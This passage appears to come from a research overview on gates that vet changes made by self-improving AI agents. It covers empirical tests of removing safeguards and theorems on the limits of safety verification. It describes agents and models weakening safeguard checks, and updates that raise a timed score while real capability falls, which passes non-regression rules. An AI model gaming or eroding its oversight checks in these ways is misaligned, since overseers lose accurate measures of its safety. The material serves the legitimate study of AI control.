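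The remove-one test needs a list of the safeguards but not a ranking. It kept every stress loop protected in both environments. It did not lower task success in AppWorld, but lowered it by 35 points in three-step OpsSim, because it kept three safeguards that used up the agent's steps. Measurement error also weakens the test. With 30 runs per check, a version with a true harm rate of 10% passes 18% of the time, and four of the six AppWorld loops ended with a margin of one. In free rewriting, the test let the model weaken the match check in all three loops, because it tests whole safeguards and not their wording.

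The team registered 177 predictions. Of these, 113 held, 49 failed, nine held in part and six could not be scored. They expected the trap veto to protect every loop in the variant without backups, but five of the six were lost. They worked out their explanation of erosion by chance in AppWorld only after an early prediction of real gains there had failed. The batch-size result deserves more confidence because they predicted it before the runs.

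The team planted most of the deletions, so the experiments show how gates respond to erosion but don't measure how common it is. Strong models also avoid some harms without being told to. As a customer service agent in a simulated shop, DeepSeek asked for confirmation before all 136 changes to customer records, even after the team had removed the rule that required it. In that case the model's own behavior is the backup, so losing the rule does no harm until someone changes the model.

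### Finite risk and unlimited improvement

These results concern particular gates. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) argues much more broadly that a gate classifying changes to a model's parameters as safe or unsafe cannot give a designer both limited total risk and endless improvement. Let *δ*ₙ be the chance that the gate accepts an unsafe *n*th change, and *a*ₙ the chance that it accepts a safe one. Total risk is limited if the sum of all the *δ*ₙ is finite, and improvement never stops if the sum of all the *a*ₙ is infinite.

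Suppose test scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for unsafe changes and 1 for safe ones. A cut-off that admits 1% of unsafe changes admits 9% of safe ones, and tightening it to admit 0.01% of unsafe changes reduces the share of safe ones admitted to 0.33%.

To turn this into a bound, let *L* be the ratio of the two densities at a given score, safe over unsafe. Then *a*ₙ is the average over unsafe changes of *L*, counted only where the gate accepts. Hölder's inequality gives, for any *α* > 1,

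*a*ₙ ≤ (average of *L*^*α*)^(1/*α*) × *δ*ₙ^(1 − 1/*α*).

With *α* = 3, the first factor in the example is *e*, so *a*ₙ ≤ 2.72 *δ*ₙ^(2/3). If the designer sets *δ*ₙ = 0.01/*n*², total risk is at most 0.016. But *a*ₙ is then at most 0.126/*n*^(4/3), and these limits add up to 0.45. Even if the system proposed a safe change in every round forever, the gate would accept fewer than one in total, on average.

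The result depends on how fast the allowed risk shrinks. Scrivens proves it for schedules that fall at least as fast as 1/*n*^*p* with *p* > 1. He concedes that a slower schedule, such as one proportional to 1/(*n* ln² *n*), may satisfy both conditions, and it does for the normal scores above. A gate can therefore, in principle, keep total risk finite and still accept an unlimited number of changes, but it accepts them slowly. Over *N* changes with a total risk of *B*, any such gate can accept on average at most *N* times the acceptance rate at *δ* = *B*/*N*, which is 87 changes when *N* is a million and *B* = 1.

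The proof also assumes that the gate never gets better at distinguishing safe changes from unsafe ones. If one batch of tests separates them by one standard deviation, *m* independent batches separate them by √*m* standard deviations. To keep *δ*ₙ at 0.01/*n*² and still accept half the safe changes, the gate would need six batches for the first change, 14 for the tenth, 23 for the hundredth and 32 for the thousandth. This slow growth in testing would satisfy both conditions indefinitely, but only if each batch added new information about safety. Ordinary batches add almost none about a masked deletion.

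Scrivens supports the assumption that safe and unsafe changes overlap by citing measurements from a companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026). In three physical systems, the two kinds of change differed by only 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations. At 0.09, a gate that admits 1% of unsafe changes admits about 1.3% of safe ones. Such a gate is nearly useless for even a single decision, so the measurements provide little evidence about better tests.

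### A verified region around a safe model

Scrivens's alternative is a gate that accepts only changes proven safe. Suppose a controller keeps at least a distance *m* from every obstacle in a set of scenarios, and moving its parameters by a distance *d* shifts its path by at most *Ld*. Every controller within *m*/*L* of the original is then safe in those scenarios. A gate that accepts only these controllers never accepts an unsafe change. In Scrivens's comparison, it accepts 500,000 of a million safe changes.

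The contrast between proof and classification is less sharp than this suggests, because the new gate also accepts or rejects changes based on one measured number, the distance from the original. The theorem does not apply to it because that number separates some of the safe changes from all the unsafe ones. The accepted changes also lie in one fixed region, so half a million of them need not add up to much improvement. With formally derived limits, the region fits about 3.5 training steps for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and 2.3 for a model with seven billion parameters.

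Scrivens also tried a much larger region on GPT-2, using an estimated *L*. He counted a change as unsafe if it doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text. All 50 changes tested inside the region were safe. But the experiment capped the radius at 2.53, while the formula gives about 97 (*m* = 16.31, *L* = 0.168). The test therefore shows that a small region was safe, but not whether the formula gives the right size.

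### A score that rises while the agent gets worse

Could any program be a perfect gate? Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that none can, if agents may be arbitrary programs. The gate has to finish on every input, accept every real improvement and accept nothing else. Let a program score 1 if it eventually outputs 1, and 0 otherwise, and let the current program *p* output 0. Now take a candidate *q* that runs the gate on the pair (*p*, *q*):

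- If the gate accepts, *q* outputs 0. It is no improvement, so the gate was wrong to accept it.
- If the gate rejects, *q* outputs 1. It is an improvement, so the gate was wrong to reject it.

A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way. A gate that flips coins does no better. If it were right at least two-thirds of the time on every pair, another program could try every sequence of flips, calculate the chance of acceptance, and accept when that chance was at least one half. That program would be a perfect gate. Hiding the gate's code makes *q* harder to write but doesn't stop it from existing. The theorem doesn't apply to a gate that consults a person.

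Real gates avoid this problem by setting a time limit on each test. If the number of candidates is also limited, a gate can test them all and find an improvement if one exists. The candidate *q* no longer works, because it would have to run the whole gate within the time limit for one test. But the guarantee then covers only the score within that limit.

Moser and colleagues show what can happen outside it. In a version with ten tasks, the agent starts by solving all ten, but too slowly to count. Each update makes one task fast and gives up another that the agent used to solve slowly:

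| Updates accepted | Solved within the limit | Solved with unlimited time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

Every update passes the non-regression rule, even with zero tolerance and a comparison against every earlier version, because the agent still solves every task it previously solved within the limit. An occasional test with a longer limit would reveal the loss that the rule misses. Nobody yet knows how quickly the true score could fall if the agent learned when to expect those longer tests.

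The example is artificial, but the greedy loops in three-step OpsSim followed a similar pattern. Success on ordinary tickets rose from 27% to 100%, while harm on trap tickets rose from 0% to 29%.

### Restrictions that restore a guarantee

Each of these guarantees depends on a restriction. Moser and colleagues discuss gates that accept a change only with proof that it is an improvement. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a statistical alternative. The gate compares the current and proposed agents in fresh, independent runs, and keeps the current one if the conditions for a valid comparison are not met.

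| Restriction | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A time limit and a fixed number of candidates | The gate finds an improvement in the timed score if there is one | The true score can fall |
| A checked proof for every change | Every accepted change is an improvement | The gate misses infinitely many real improvements |
| Changes only within a verified region | No accepted change is unsafe in the scenarios covered | Improvement stops at the edge of the region |
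| Fresh, independent runs of both agents | A limit on the chance of a wrong acceptance | The tasks may not measure what was lost |
| Exact harm tests with each safeguard removed | Deleting whole safeguards cannot reduce a margin of two | A rewrite can weaken a safeguard, or the model can change |

The theoretical papers are preprints, and the limits they prove apply only loosely to the gates agents use now. Undecidability is not the main obstacle for a gate with time limits. Scrivens's theorem covers continuous changes to parameters, but a harness is text, and he leaves discrete changes to future work. Moser and colleagues provide computer-checked proofs of their main theorems, which confirm the logic but do not establish that arbitrary programs are a good model of real agents.

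Soni points out that his release gate checks a model that leaves out the learned scoring function. He also notes that passing the checks at every release so far doesn't prove that future growth cannot break the rules.
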